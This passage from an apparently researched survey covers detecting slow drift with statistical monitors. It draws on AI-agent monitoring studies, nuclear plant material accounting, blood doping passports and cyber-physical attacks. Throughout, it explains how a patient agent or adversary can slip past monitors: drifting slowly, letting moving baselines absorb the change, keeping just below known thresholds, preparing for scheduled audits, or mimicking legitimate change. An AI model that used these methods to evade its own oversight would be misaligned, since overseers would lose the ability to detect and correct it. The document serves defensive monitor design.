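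By step 126, the share of safe tools had fallen to about 37%, roughly half its original level. Whether detection at that point is soon enough depends on what the agent could do before then. Fernandez gives no false-alarm rate for the threshold, so the detection delay is hard to compare with the delays in the theorems or those of other detectors.

Other runs in the study suggest how the monitor responds to slower drift. In a simulation where only tool use changed, the alarm came 206 steps after the drift began in a 300-step run and 744 steps after it began in a 1,000-step run. The longer run apparently spread the same change over more steps, so both alarms came about four-fifths of the way through the change. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would usually catch the slower drift at a lower level than the faster one, as it did with Gan's ramps.

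For comparison, Fernandez ran a detector that compared the agent's recent tool use with its own history. The detector's score rose to 0.388, then fell to 0.270 over the last 38 steps as the drifted behaviour entered the history. This is the absorption described earlier, but the run was too short to show that the detector would have missed the drift. Fernandez acknowledges that an agent could in principle also evade the fixed-record measure by deliberately keeping it low while drifting.

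### Learning and slow defection in a group of agents

A fixed record is a problem when agents are supposed to learn. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that asked one another questions. Each agent had its own memory, and all of them ran on GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments. The answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that did not replace old answers soon got only about 20% of those 10 questions right, so the agents had to keep updating their memories.

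Helm and colleagues reduced the differences between the group of agents' answers at different times to one number per step, and monitored it with a Shewhart chart. The chart repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned when its baseline was fixed, but raised few when the baseline followed the last 200 steps.

The researchers then scripted one agent to give a false answer increasingly often. When the frequency rose quickly, the chart with the moving baseline clearly detected the change, and the other agents' accuracy fell sharply but partly recovered. When the frequency rose slowly, the score stayed mostly within the chart's limits, and the other agents' accuracy declined gradually but ended lower than after the fast change.

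Helm and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times, with a simple formula in place of the language model, to estimate how often alarms occurred. The slow change caused fewer alarms than the fast one at every threshold they tried. At the highest threshold, five standard deviations, the slow change was nearly indistinguishable from no change.

The chart could not have run live as tested, because each step's number depended partly on data from later steps. A live version would need a reference period to set the scale, and an adversary active during that period could distort the scale.

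Helm and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a slow enough defection can shift the group by any amount up to a ceiling without noticeably raising the alarm rate of a chart with a moving baseline. One assumption is that a given number of false answers has the same effect however thinly the adversary spreads them over time, which may not hold if agents correct one another's errors in the meantime. The proof also assumes that scores are independent in normal operation, which the researchers say was not true even in their simulation.

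They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every slow adversary. This seems plausible if the monitor has only the agents' answers, since learning and defection can then produce the same data. An operator who can check some answers against the truth has more evidence.

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) uses questions with known answers to monitor panels of language models, comparing the members' patterns of errors in two periods. When a tenth of the later period's data came from after an adversary became active, the measured change was 0.036, barely above the 0.033 that chance alone produced. When a fifth did, the change was 0.074. Known answers therefore help, but a window detector can still miss a change that affects only a small part of the data.

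### Models that adapt to a detector

The defecting agent in Helm and colleagues' simulation followed its script regardless of the chart, and they say they did not study adversaries that adapt to the monitor. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a capable language model can pace its own drift to avoid a sequential detector. The closest experiment is in Singh (2026), *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, where an external attacker knew a monitor's rule and current statistic. Live monitoring still reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks.

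It is unknown whether current models could judge how much change a detector tolerates and stay within that limit over thousands of actions, or whether any would try without being told to. Results from the models tested may not apply to stronger ones. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Şenol notes that the models in the conversation study were not the strongest available.

A more capable model might be better at controlling the pace of its drift. It might also behave more consistently in normal operation, which would reduce the noise and make a small shift easier to detect. An experiment could measure the net effect as the studies of industrial plants do, by reporting how much the model achieves before an alarm when the detector is set to a given mean time between false alarms.

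## Records from monitoring systems in use

In an experiment, the researchers know when a change began and how large it was. People who run working monitors often learn this only much later, and must decide in the meantime what to do when the numbers look wrong. Detailed accounts describe how people at nuclear plants in Japan and Britain handled discrepancies that built up over months or years. The official explanations are poor measurement in Japan and a broken pipe in Britain, so neither case is an evasion. In sport, by contrast, many of the athletes whose blood is monitored have a strong motive to avoid an alarm.

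### Plutonium discrepancies at Tokai

The reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan began extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel in 1977. For each shipment, the power station calculated how much plutonium the fuel should contain, and the plant's staff measured the amount in the dissolved fuel when it reached an input tank. By September 2002, the measured total was 206 kg below the calculated total. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, puts this at about 25 "significant quantities". A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect if it is diverted.

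The government published the figure in January 2003. In April, Japan's science ministry (文部科学省) accounted for most of it in a report whose title translates as *Improvements in Material Accounting at the Tokai Reprocessing Facility* (2003).

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Went to the waste tanks without passing through the input tank | 106 kg |
| Decayed before anyone measured it | 29 kg |
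| Stuck to discarded fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

All three causes recurred as the plant processed more fuel, so the discrepancy kept growing, as it would have with a steady theft. Explaining the discrepancy took years because the staff could not measure the waste well enough. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the liquid waste. The results, which reached the Japanese authorities in 1998, differed from the operator's figures. Better methods of analysis followed, but the corrected accounts came only in 2003. The ministry acknowledged that this had taken too long.

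The ministry considered the remaining 59 kg consistent with measurement and calculation errors, and the IAEA agreed. Lyman, a critic of the safeguards system, doubts that anyone could know the corrections so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in cladding and liquid waste.

Whether the 59 kg discrepancy is reassuring also depends on what kind of error remains. Lyman gives about 1% as the typical measurement error at reprocessing plants. The plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). If the same 1% error affected every measurement, the total error would be about 69 kg, and 59 kg would be unremarkable. If the errors were independent from year to year, they would have partly cancelled, leaving a total error of about 14 kg, less than a quarter of the discrepancy. The Karlsruhe calculations showed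 the same dependence on a constant bias.

The case shows that inspectors and operators can tolerate a large, growing discrepancy for years. A thief could not necessarily have taken all 206 kg, though, because more than half of it was in the waste. Inspections and physical surveillance also protected the plant, and the IAEA relied on them as well as on the accounts when it concluded that nobody had diverted any plutonium.

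At a separate Tokai plant, which made plutonium fuel, the operator knew about the discrepancy but resisted the investigation needed to resolve it. Powder had been sticking to the equipment since the plant opened in 1988, and by 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. Lyman reports that the instrument used to measure this residue had an uncertainty of about 15%. That is roughly 10 kg, so even if the measured residue matched the missing amount, the measurement could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

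The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed glove boxes, remove the powder and measure it directly. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, a US campaign group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that officials then confirmed a build-up of plutonium dust in 17 glove boxes. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the discrepancy was below 10 kg. Most false alarms cost far less to investigate, but the case shows why an operator might prefer to leave an alarm unresolved.

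### The leak at THORP

THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, also compared the calculated contents of incoming fuel with measurements in its input tanks. In 2004 a pipe feeding one of these tanks began to crack. By the time anyone noticed, 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel, containing about 20 tonnes of uranium and at least 160 kg of plutonium, had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. The cell's steel lining held all of it, and nobody was hurt.

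The table shows when the signs appeared, based mainly on Nuclear Engineering International's account of the operator's inquiry. The plant processed fuel in campaigns, one customer at a time, and the normal margin for the difference between calculated and measured uranium was ±0.45%.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | First campaign 0.59% short | Staff thought it too small to matter |
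| 28 August 2004 | 50 g of uranium per litre in a sample from a sump (a drain in the cell floor) | Result did not reach decision-makers |
| November 2004 | Uranium in another sump | No recorded action |
| 15 January 2005 | Liquid in the sump rises 8 cm, cell warms by 3°C | None |
| February 2005 | More uranium in a sump sample | No recorded action |
| 17 March 2005 | Second campaign 3% short | Staff suspected a calculation error |
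| 13–14 April 2005 | Final figures for the first and third campaigns: 3.9% and 9% short | Managers requested a camera inspection |
| 20 April 2005 | Camera shows the liquid | Plant already shut down |

The plant's safety case had assumed that staff would find such a leak within a few days. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, say finding it took at least eight months longer largely because staff tolerated alarms. The gauge in the sump had been in a "low" alarm state for 85% of its operating time since 2000. It gave more than 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, or about one every two or three days. Operators investigated two of them, according to the US Department of Energy bulletin *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). The gauge was also faulty and read normal when the camera found the leak.

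Alarms from the rest of the plant made matters worse. Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*, which draws on the regulator's 2007 report, describes a screen on which each new alarm pushed older ones down, sometimes by several pages. An alarm that nobody dealt with promptly was likely to be forgotten.

Staff also believed that a modern, fully welded plant could not leak, so they looked for mistakes in the paperwork. They believed this even though an earlier leak, found in 1998, had gone unnoticed for years. The investigation of that leak produced 28 recommendations, mostly about sumps and their gauges, but nobody formally recorded how far the plant had carried them out.

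Judging each campaign separately against a fixed margin is a stateless test. A CUSUM would probably have helped little, though, because there were only three campaigns to accumulate and the final figures could take more than a month to calculate. More frequent comparisons might have helped more. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), an account from the operator's side, reports that the volumes leaving one tank and arriving in the next increasingly differed. Operators did not routinely look at those records, and the difference became noticeable only once the leak was large.

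Lyman points out that in 2001 the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accounting at THORP as fully operational, and calls the claim a bluff. There may be a less damning explanation, because the liquid escaped on its way to the tank where staff measured it. A balance that started from that measurement would not have included the lost material, however often staff drew it up. Much of the missing plutonium at the Tokai reprocessing plant had also bypassed the input tank.

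THORP is good evidence about how people respond to ambiguous alarms but weaker evidence about slow drift, because the leak grew sharply in January 2005 and by April the shortfall was 20 times the normal margin. Someone diverting material deliberately could have kept the loss smaller, but would also have had to worry about more attentive staff.

### The Athlete Biological Passport

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which improves endurance. Before the Athlete Biological Passport, skiing and cycling federations barred athletes from starting if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. Athletes with a naturally low level can raise it the most before reaching a fixed limit. According to *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping*, the passport came into use in cycling in 2009, the same year the World Anti-Doping Agency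 officially adopted it.

The passport compares each blood sample with the athlete's own history. As *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* explains, a Bayesian model calculates a range of expected values for the athlete and updates it with each new result. A value outside the range can lead to a direct test for a banned substance or itself count as evidence of doping. The personal range is narrower than one for the whole population, so smaller changes stand out. But if an athlete was already doping when the first samples were taken, those samples would distort the range, much as a loss before the first material balance distorts a plant's baseline.

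In 2011, Ashenden and colleagues tested the passport on ten volunteers who received small, repeated doses of EPO. The passport flagged none of them during treatment, which lasted eight weeks according to *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, a review of this research. The volunteers' total haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, rose by up to 10%. According to the review, a 5% rise is enough to improve performance at sea level.

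This was possible partly because the passport measures the concentration of haemoglobin in a sample instead of the total amount in the body, and the two can diverge when plasma volume changes. The monitor in the example of the connected water tanks also did not directly measure the quantity that mattered.

With only ten volunteers, the result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also took no samples after the treatment ended, which the review lists as a limitation. The body temporarily makes fewer new red cells when someone stops taking EPO, and the passport includes a count of young red cells, so it might have flagged some of the volunteers later. In the Karlsruhe study, too, the CUSUM detected a loss mostly after the loss had stopped.

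*Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (2019) describes a later trial with a very different result. The passport identified 91.3% of the treated subjects. The blood values of one subject it missed varied about as much as those of someone on a placebo. The researchers expected the passport to do worse in real use, because athletes may take smaller doses and testers don't know when they take them. They also mention a study in which every subject had at least one suspicious or abnormal result, but that study started with a period of very high doses.

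Detection rates in these studies range from zero to 100%, and much of the difference probably comes from the size of the change in the blood. The studies also differed in sampling times and in what counted as a detection, so the percentages are not directly comparable. None of them tested athletes who saw their own results and adjusted to them.

Researchers have looked for other signals that small doses might affect more strongly. *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* (2017) measured gene activity in the blood of 14 trained volunteers. Of 45 candidate markers, nine changed during treatment and stayed changed afterwards. One of the nine also changed immediately after exercise, so testers would have to allow for an athlete's recent training.

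The passport now has a second module, for steroids, as *Personalized Therapeutic Advances in Erythropoietin Signaling* describes. This widens the range of substances it covers but does not solve the problem of small EPO doses. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a review from August 2026, still describes detecting EPO doping as a significant challenge, and the blood values it lists for the passport are mostly familiar.

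### Why Stuxnet is a different kind of case

The Stuxnet worm is often cited as an example of a stealthy attack. Its best-known version hid by replaying recorded normal readings to the operators while it drove Iranian centrifuges far outside their usual speeds. It did not rely on slow drift to pass a statistical test, and a simple threshold on genuine speed readings could have caught such large changes.

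The attack on the centrifuges relied mainly on falsified readings, so it is weak evidence of how much slow drift a detector would miss. The sabotage did continue for months, with long pauses, which may have made the broken centrifuges look like ordinary failures to someone counting breakdowns.

### Evasions that leave no record

In at least one known case, someone deliberately took nuclear material a little at a time. In 1992 an employee of the Luch plant in Podolsk, Russia, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over several months. According to Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, the plant accepted some loss of material as unavoidable, and the thefts did not stand out from it. Zaitseva and Steinhausler report that the thief worked on weighing and accounting for the material. PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* reports that nobody at the plant noticed anything missing before the arrest.

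An accepted loss hides small thefts much as a CUSUM's slack hides small shifts. It is unclear whether the plant applied any statistical test to its records, so this is evidence about a loose allowance, not a well-designed detector.

Police caught the thief by chance at a railway station during an unrelated investigation, according to *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002), a review of nuclear smuggling from the former Soviet Union. Its table lists 18 significant incidents between 1991 and 2001. The table reports that someone discovered material missing in only two of them, one involving fuel rods at a naval base and the other the stock of an abandoned institute in Sukhumi, Georgia. Most of the others became known through arrests, undercover operations, tips or chance finds. The table attributes none of them to a statistical test of material balances.

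Potter and Sokova think it very likely that the true number of incidents is much larger and that the known ones are unrepresentative. Many of the known thieves were amateurs who had trouble finding a buyer. A more careful thief with a buyer waiting would be less likely to appear in the table.

The same selection problem affects any attempt to judge a monitor by its history. If an evasion succeeds, the monitor's records look normal, and the case becomes known only if something else exposes it. Suppose ten people had evaded a monitor and each had a 5% chance of being exposed in some other way. The chance that none of the ten cases was known would be 60%. An operator who has never heard of a successful evasion has therefore learned very little from that, unless such evasions usually come to light by other means. The lack of known cases is also no evidence that evasion is common.

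The changes a monitor detects are also a biased sample, because large and abrupt changes are easier to catch. Trials like those of the blood passport avoid this problem, since the researchers know who received the drug. At a working plant, the nearest equivalent is a thorough physical check done without waiting for an alarm. Civil conflict kept Russian inspectors out of the Sukhumi institute for five years. When they returned in 1997, they compared its stock with the 1992 inventory and found up to 2 kg of highly enriched uranium missing.

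## Monitor designs that resist small steps

A slow change can escape detection because it is too small relative to the noise or the slack, because a window drops earlier evidence, or because a moving baseline absorbs it. An operator can prevent absorption by fixing the baseline, and can reduce the loss of earlier evidence by carrying it forward. Stateful tests and integral control in plants, medians in retrained detectors, and paired tests on material balances are partial remedies of this kind. Small changes are harder to handle because no test can detect a change if the data contain no evidence of it. The operator then has to collect more informative data or ensure that small changes do little harm.

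### A fixed reference with a tolerated corridor

A sensitive detector with a fixed baseline soon raises an alarm about harmless changes. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with glucose readings from a volunteer with type 1 diabetes who wore an automatic insulin pump. The researchers used 100 overnight readings as the baseline and ran four standard sequential tests on the readings that followed. All four raised an alarm within 39 readings, a little over three hours, while glucose was still well within the normal range of 4 to 12 mmol/L.

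Bastian and colleagues propose testing whether the mean has moved more than a set distance Δ from its starting value. Their method first looks for change points by comparing neighbouring blocks of many lengths. It then compares the average since the latest detected change with the reference average, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds Δ by more than chance would explain. With Δ set at 4 mmol/L, it raised no alarm in the 50 hours of data.

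The method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. In simulations, this limit was 5% and Δ was twice the standard deviation of the noise. When the mean stayed strictly inside the corridor, the false-alarm rate was zero to two decimal places in every setting. With 200 reference observations and independent noise, the best version detected 88% of the streams that left the corridor by 0.2 to 2 standard deviations, and 97% of those that left it by 2 to 4.

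Because the reference never moves, it cannot absorb a drift. But an agent can stay inside the corridor indefinitely with almost no risk of an alarm. That is acceptable for glucose, where only the level matters and the corridor contains only safe levels. Someone siphoning off material, however, can take as much as the corridor allows at every step, so the total loss has no limit.

Ramps are another weak point, because the theory assumes the mean jumps and then stays constant for a while. During a steady climb, the average since the last detected change lags behind the current mean, so the alarm may come well after the mean has left the corridor.

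The operator can also track the largest Δ that the data currently rule out, instead of choosing one value in advance. Bastian and colleagues did this with 625 German opinion polls. For the Christian Democrats, the established deviation from the reference rose from about 0.75 percentage points to almost 4 in the spring of 2021. Most changes took three to five weeks to detect, but one took three and a half months.

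### Several time scales with one false-alarm budget

No single slack is best for both small and large shifts, but an operator can run two CUSUMs with different slacks and divide the permitted false alarms between them. If each gives a false alarm every 20,000 steps on average, the pair gives one roughly every 10,000 steps. Khan's approximation shows that dividing the false alarms this way adds little detection delay.

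| Detector (a false alarm about every 10,000 steps) | Delay for a shift of 1 | Delay for a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM tuned to 1 | 15 | 2,820 |
| CUSUM tuned to 0.1 | 42 | 605 |
| Both, sharing the budget | at most 16 | at most 734 |

The pair is nearly as fast as the better CUSUM in each column. An operator could add a third CUSUM for even smaller shifts, but every detector's delay approaches its mean time between false alarms as the shift shrinks toward zero.

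*TWIN* (Bastian and Kutta, 2025) covers all time scales with a single threshold. Its detector compares the most recent observations with the earliest ones, using every window length up to half the record. It gives short windows almost as much weight as long ones, so it can detect a large change before a long window fills. The threshold limits the total probability of a false alarm over all window lengths and all future steps.

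As the record grows, the detector can use longer blocks at both ends and find smaller changes. With a reference sample of 1,000 observations, established tests of this type can reliably detect only shifts well above 1/√1,000, or about 0.03 standard deviations. If the process then stays normal for another 99,000 observations, the corresponding figure for TWIN is about 0.003, ignoring logarithmic factors.

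That improvement depends on the long normal period. If a small shift begins right after the reference sample, the longer blocks of early data soon consist mostly of shifted observations, and the difference between early and recent data shrinks. With shorter windows, the early block still comes only from the original sample, but there is too little data to reveal a very small shift. A steady ramp does not escape detection in this way, because the newest data keep moving away from the oldest.

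The method also has to compare more windows as the record grows, up to half a million for each new observation after a million steps. Each comparison requires little computation with running totals, but an operator who monitors thousands of signals might prefer a few parallel CUSUMs.

### E-detectors

The thresholds of an ordinary CUSUM are reliable only if the operator knows how the scores vary in normal operation. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a method that needs much weaker assumptions. For example, the operator may need to know only that every score lies between 0 and 1 and that, in acceptable operation, the next score averages at most μ₀ whatever came before.

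The method resembles a series of bets. At every step, the operator adds one unit of imaginary money to the stake and bets that the next score will be above μ₀:

Mₙ = (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)(1 + λ(xₙ − μ₀)), with M₀ = 0

Here λ is the size of the bet, chosen small enough that the stake never becomes negative. In acceptable operation no bet makes a profit on average, so after n steps the stake averages at most n, the amount paid in. Likewise, the average stake at the time of an alarm is at most the average number of steps taken. If the detector raises an alarm when the stake reaches γ, the average number of steps before a false alarm is therefore at least γ. The argument does not require the scores to be independent or to follow any particular distribution.

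Shin and colleagues also describe a version that keeps only the most successful series of bets, as a CUSUM does, instead of adding them all. If the bets are likelihood ratios for normal scores, adding them gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, and keeping only the most successful gives a CUSUM with the textbook threshold of log γ. That threshold makes the CUSUM much slower than Shiryaev–Roberts to detect small shifts.

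The best bet size depends on the size of the shift, so Shin and colleagues combine several sizes. They demonstrated the method on a basketball team's results over several seasons, which tests it realistically on changing data but not against an adversary. An e-detector carries evidence forward and keeps its standard fixed, but it does not count drift that leaves the average below μ₀. If normal scores average 0.3 and the operator sets μ₀ at 0.4 to be safe, an agent can raise the average by 0.1 without the increase counting as evidence of a change.

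### More independent sensors

M sensors that observe the same shift with independent noise provide M times as much evidence per step as one sensor. A hundred sensors can detect a shift of 0.1 as easily as one sensor can detect a shift of 1. For an adversary who cares about the total shift, the bound on damage falls by a factor of √M, so 25 sensors reduce it to a fifth.

*Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks* calculates how many sensors an operator needs to detect a change within a deadline. The adversary has limited resources to disguise the change and must divide them among all the sensors, while the operator compares the sum of the readings with a threshold at each step. In one example, the undisguised shift was 0.1 standard deviations per sensor and the deadline was 15 steps. With 25 sensors, the worst-case probability of missing the deadline was below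 5%.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the detector had a 10% chance of a false alarm at every step. Even with no change, it would run for 15 steps without an alarm only 21% of the time. If the operator accepted only one false alarm in 1,000 steps, the detector would need about 475 sensors by the same formula, even against an adversary who made no effort to hide. A test that accumulated evidence over the 15 steps would need fewer.

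Adding sensors does not help much if their errors have a common cause. If every instrument at a plant uses the same faulty reference standard, averaging their readings leaves the bias unchanged. Extra sensors also give no benefit if one break-in gives the attacker control of all of them.

### Watermarking

In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), Mo and Sinopoli considered an attacker who records normal sensor readings and replays them while sabotaging the plant. The replayed readings can pass the usual tests because they were once genuine. Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, known only to the defender, to the actuator commands. Old recordings lack the plant's response to this signal, so replaying them makes the residuals larger than normal.

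The strength of the test depends on how the defender uses the secret signal. Suppose the signal's effect on each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, in units of the residual's normal noise, and the attacker's false readings omit it. If the defender only looks for an increase in the residual's variance, the evidence is about 0.000025 per step, and with γ at 10,000, detection takes roughly 6,600 steps. If the defender instead compares each residual with the signal sent at that step, the evidence is 0.005 per step, and detection takes about 600 steps.

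A stronger watermark exposes an attack sooner but disturbs the process more, because the actuators carry out the random commands. This causes wear and makes control less precise at every step, even if nobody ever attacks.

Watermarking makes it risky for an attacker to fabricate the readings completely, which no ordinary test of residuals can do if the attacker is fully informed. It does not protect against an agent who changes the real process slowly or adds a small error to genuine readings, because those readings still contain the response to the watermark. The defender also has to keep the signal secret, because an attacker who can see the commands as they go out can include the expected response in the false readings.

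### The sign and order of residuals

In normal operation, residuals should fall above and below zero in no particular order. The monitor in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) checks this with two tests on a sliding window of residuals from each sensor. The symmetry test ranks the residuals by size and compares the total ranks of the positive and negative ones. The runs test counts how often the residuals switch between rising and falling.

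They simulated attacks on a small vehicle's speed sensor with windows of 100 readings. One attack pushed the residuals to one side and made them less variable, and the other imposed a repeating pattern of rises and falls. The table gives the share of steps that raised an alarm with each test set to a 5% false alarm rate.

| | Symmetry test | Runs test | Threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
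| One-sided attack | 99.8% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Patterned attack | 4% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

Each new test caught the attack it was suited to, and the older detectors caught neither. In another simulation, the CUSUM caught a third attack that both new tests missed, so the old and new tests complement each other. The researchers also falsified the heading sensor of a real vehicle in two attacks, and the vehicle drove into a restricted area both times. The threshold test missed both attacks, but the alarm rate of one of the new tests rose each time.

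These attacks were not designed to evade the new tests, but Bonczek and colleagues also calculate what a fully informed attacker could do. Over a long window, such an attacker can hold at most about 29% of the residuals at the detector's threshold without triggering the symmetry test, because large residuals also have high ranks. With a simple threshold detector, this cuts the average push to about 29% of what it would be without the symmetry test, though an unstable process could still drift without limit.

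The symmetry test works less well on a small shift with normal noise. Given the test's known efficiency, a lasting shift of 0.1 would raise the alarm rate in a window of 100 from 5% to only about 16%. The monitor also discards older windows. Because single false alarms are so common, the operator has to watch the alarm rate instead of investigating each alarm.

*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) presents a monitor that needs almost no stored data. It squares and combines the residuals from all sensors, records only whether the result is above or below its usual median, and runs two CUSUMs on these records. At the paper's setting, each CUSUM should raise an alarm at one step in six. The operator suspects an attack if the recent alarm rate leaves the range from about 10% to 23%.

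In a simulated vehicle, this monitor detected two attacks that an ordinary CUSUM missed. Both attacks had replaced the usual noise with values of constant size, which made the readings suspiciously regular. A slow drift with normal noise would be much harder to detect, because squaring the residual discards its sign. With one sensor, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises the chance of a result above the median from 50% to 50.2%. If a monitor recorded the sign of the residual itself, the chance of a positive sign would rise from 50% to 54%. Bonczek and Bezzo recommend pairing their monitor with a CUSUM because their monitor also ignores the size of a deviation.

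### Three tests for a power grid

Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, combine tests so that some catch attacks that others miss. Their main detector is similar to a CUSUM. At each step it estimates which meters someone may be falsifying and by how much, and adds up the evidence. To limit false alarms, it assumes that any attack exceeds a minimum size, which works much like a CUSUM's slack.

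They add a stateless test with a high threshold to catch short bursts, whose effect on a CUSUM may fade during the pauses between them. For attacks below the minimum size, they add a window test that needs no description of the attack. It divides the possible sizes of the combined residual into five ranges, each of which should normally contain a fifth of the values, and checks whether the last 80 values follow that distribution.

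In a simulated grid with 23 meters, the researchers compared the main detector alone with all three tests together, at about 15,000 steps between false alarms. When the attacker only injected false data, of up to 0.9 standard deviations of a meter's noise, the additional tests shortened the average detection delay from 48 steps to 39. They slightly slowed the detection of larger false data, because all three tests had to share the permitted false alarms. When the attacker combined false data of up to 0.5 standard deviations with weak random noise, the three tests together missed far fewer attacks within 50 steps than the main detector alone. Against intermittent attacks, the three tests together were clearly better only when false alarms were rare.

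In all these attacks, the false data changed at random from step to step, making the readings more erratic without pushing them steadily in one direction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow drift. The detector makes its predictions with a filter that keeps updating its estimate of the grid's state from the same readings. If false readings drifted slowly and consistently across the meters, the filter would probably treat much of the drift as a real change in the grid.

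### Secret and random thresholds

An attacker who controls the readings and knows the threshold can stay just below it. An operator can make this risky by changing the threshold at random. Suppose a stateless test normally uses a threshold of 3 standard deviations, but uses 2 in a randomly chosen 1% of steps. False alarms then come about every 320 steps instead of every 370. An attacker who holds the reading just below 3 triggers an alarm after about 100 steps on average. To stay undetected indefinitely, the attacker must keep it below 2. A fixed threshold with the same false-alarm rate would be about 2.95, so randomness reduces the largest deviation an attacker can sustain undetected by almost a third.

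The operator can publish this scheme as long as the draw for the next step stays secret. That makes it more robust than a fixed secret threshold, which the attacker may learn from a leak or by watching when alarms occur.

Neither kind of secrecy helps much against a small lasting change in the real process. A CUSUM tuned to the shift already has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule, even when its threshold is public, so randomising the threshold cannot shorten that delay. Kurt and colleagues point out that an attacker with incomplete knowledge of their detector can still use very small false values. Calculating the detector's current sum would be impractical for that attacker because it depends on readings from the whole grid, but a cautious attacker doesn't need to know the sum.

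### Limits, reviews and audits

A hard limit restricts the outcome itself, so it works even if the detector never raises an alarm. An overflow pipe, for example, keeps a tank from flooding the room even if every level sensor is wrong. The limit does not depend on a baseline or on past data, so an agent gains nothing by moving toward it slowly. But the agent can still do anything that stays below the limit, and a limit on the amount taken per step does not restrict the total. To limit theft, the operator needs to cap the cumulative amount, using a measurement that the thief cannot alter. Hard limits also occasionally block legitimate activity, so operators tend to set them generously.

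Reviewed updates address absorption by keeping the detector's baseline fixed until a person approves a new one. This helps only if the reviewer compares the proposed baseline with the original as well as the current one, because small approved changes can otherwise add up to a large one. An operator could also limit the total approved change and require a thorough inspection before anyone may exceed that limit. Reviews take up the reviewers' time, and the baseline may be out of date while they decide. Reviewers may also become less careful after approving many harmless updates.

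A scheduled audit directly measures the quantity that matters, whether or not anything looks wrong. This makes it most useful against the smallest shifts, which take longest to detect. The table multiplies each detection delay of a correctly tuned CUSUM with γ = 10,000 by the size of the shift. The last column assumes that a perfect audit happens every 1,000 steps and that the agent starts just after an audit.

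| Shift per step | Average total before the alarm | Average total with audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | at most 15 |
| 0.1 | 60 | at most 60 |
| 0.01 | 56 | at most 10 |
| 0.001 | 9 | at most 1 |

An agent that knows the audit schedule can prepare for each audit. Someone who has raised the level in a tank can lower it again beforehand, though a thief would have to return the material. Audits at completely random times avoid this but put no upper limit on the gap between audits. If they come every 1,000 steps on average, about 5% of gaps exceed 3,000 steps. An operator can instead hold one audit at a random time in each block of 1,000 steps, which limits the gap to 2,000 steps.

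An audit can be no more accurate than its measurements, as the dispute over the glove boxes at Tokai showed. Auditors also need to be independent of the people they check, because a thief may help keep the accounts, as happened at the Luch plant.

### Deciding which change to accept

Every design with a fixed reference eventually raises an alarm about legitimate change. If the operator responds by moving the reference, an agent may be able to move it too. The operator often cannot distinguish legitimate change from evasion using the data alone, because a new season, a software update and a patient adversary can all shift the scores by the same amount.

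A detector can account for a legitimate change if the operator can describe it in advance. *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) does this with two CUSUMs. One accumulates evidence for the harmful change relative to the baseline, and the other relative to the legitimate change. The detector raises an alarm only when both have reached their thresholds.

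This is necessary when, for example, normal scores average 0, a legitimate change moves them to 2 and a harmful one moves them to 1. A CUSUM designed to detect the harmful change would also respond to the legitimate one. Running the two CUSUMs side by side would not work either, because the one that separates harmful from legitimate change can reach its threshold while scores are still normal. In one version, Chen and colleagues start this second CUSUM only after the first has reached its threshold. In a faster version, both run from the beginning, but the second restarts whenever the first returns to zero.

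They prove that for large γ, any detector's delay is at least about log γ divided by the smaller of two KL divergences, the harmful change's divergence from the baseline and its divergence from the legitimate change. The slower version takes at most about twice this minimum. But if the harmful change differs from the legitimate one by only 0.1 standard deviations, detection takes hundreds of steps, even when the departure from the baseline is obvious. An agent that can imitate a legitimate change is therefore about as hard to detect as one that makes a very small change. The theory also assumes that only one of the two changes happens, so it does not cover an agent that waits for a legitimate change and then adds to it.

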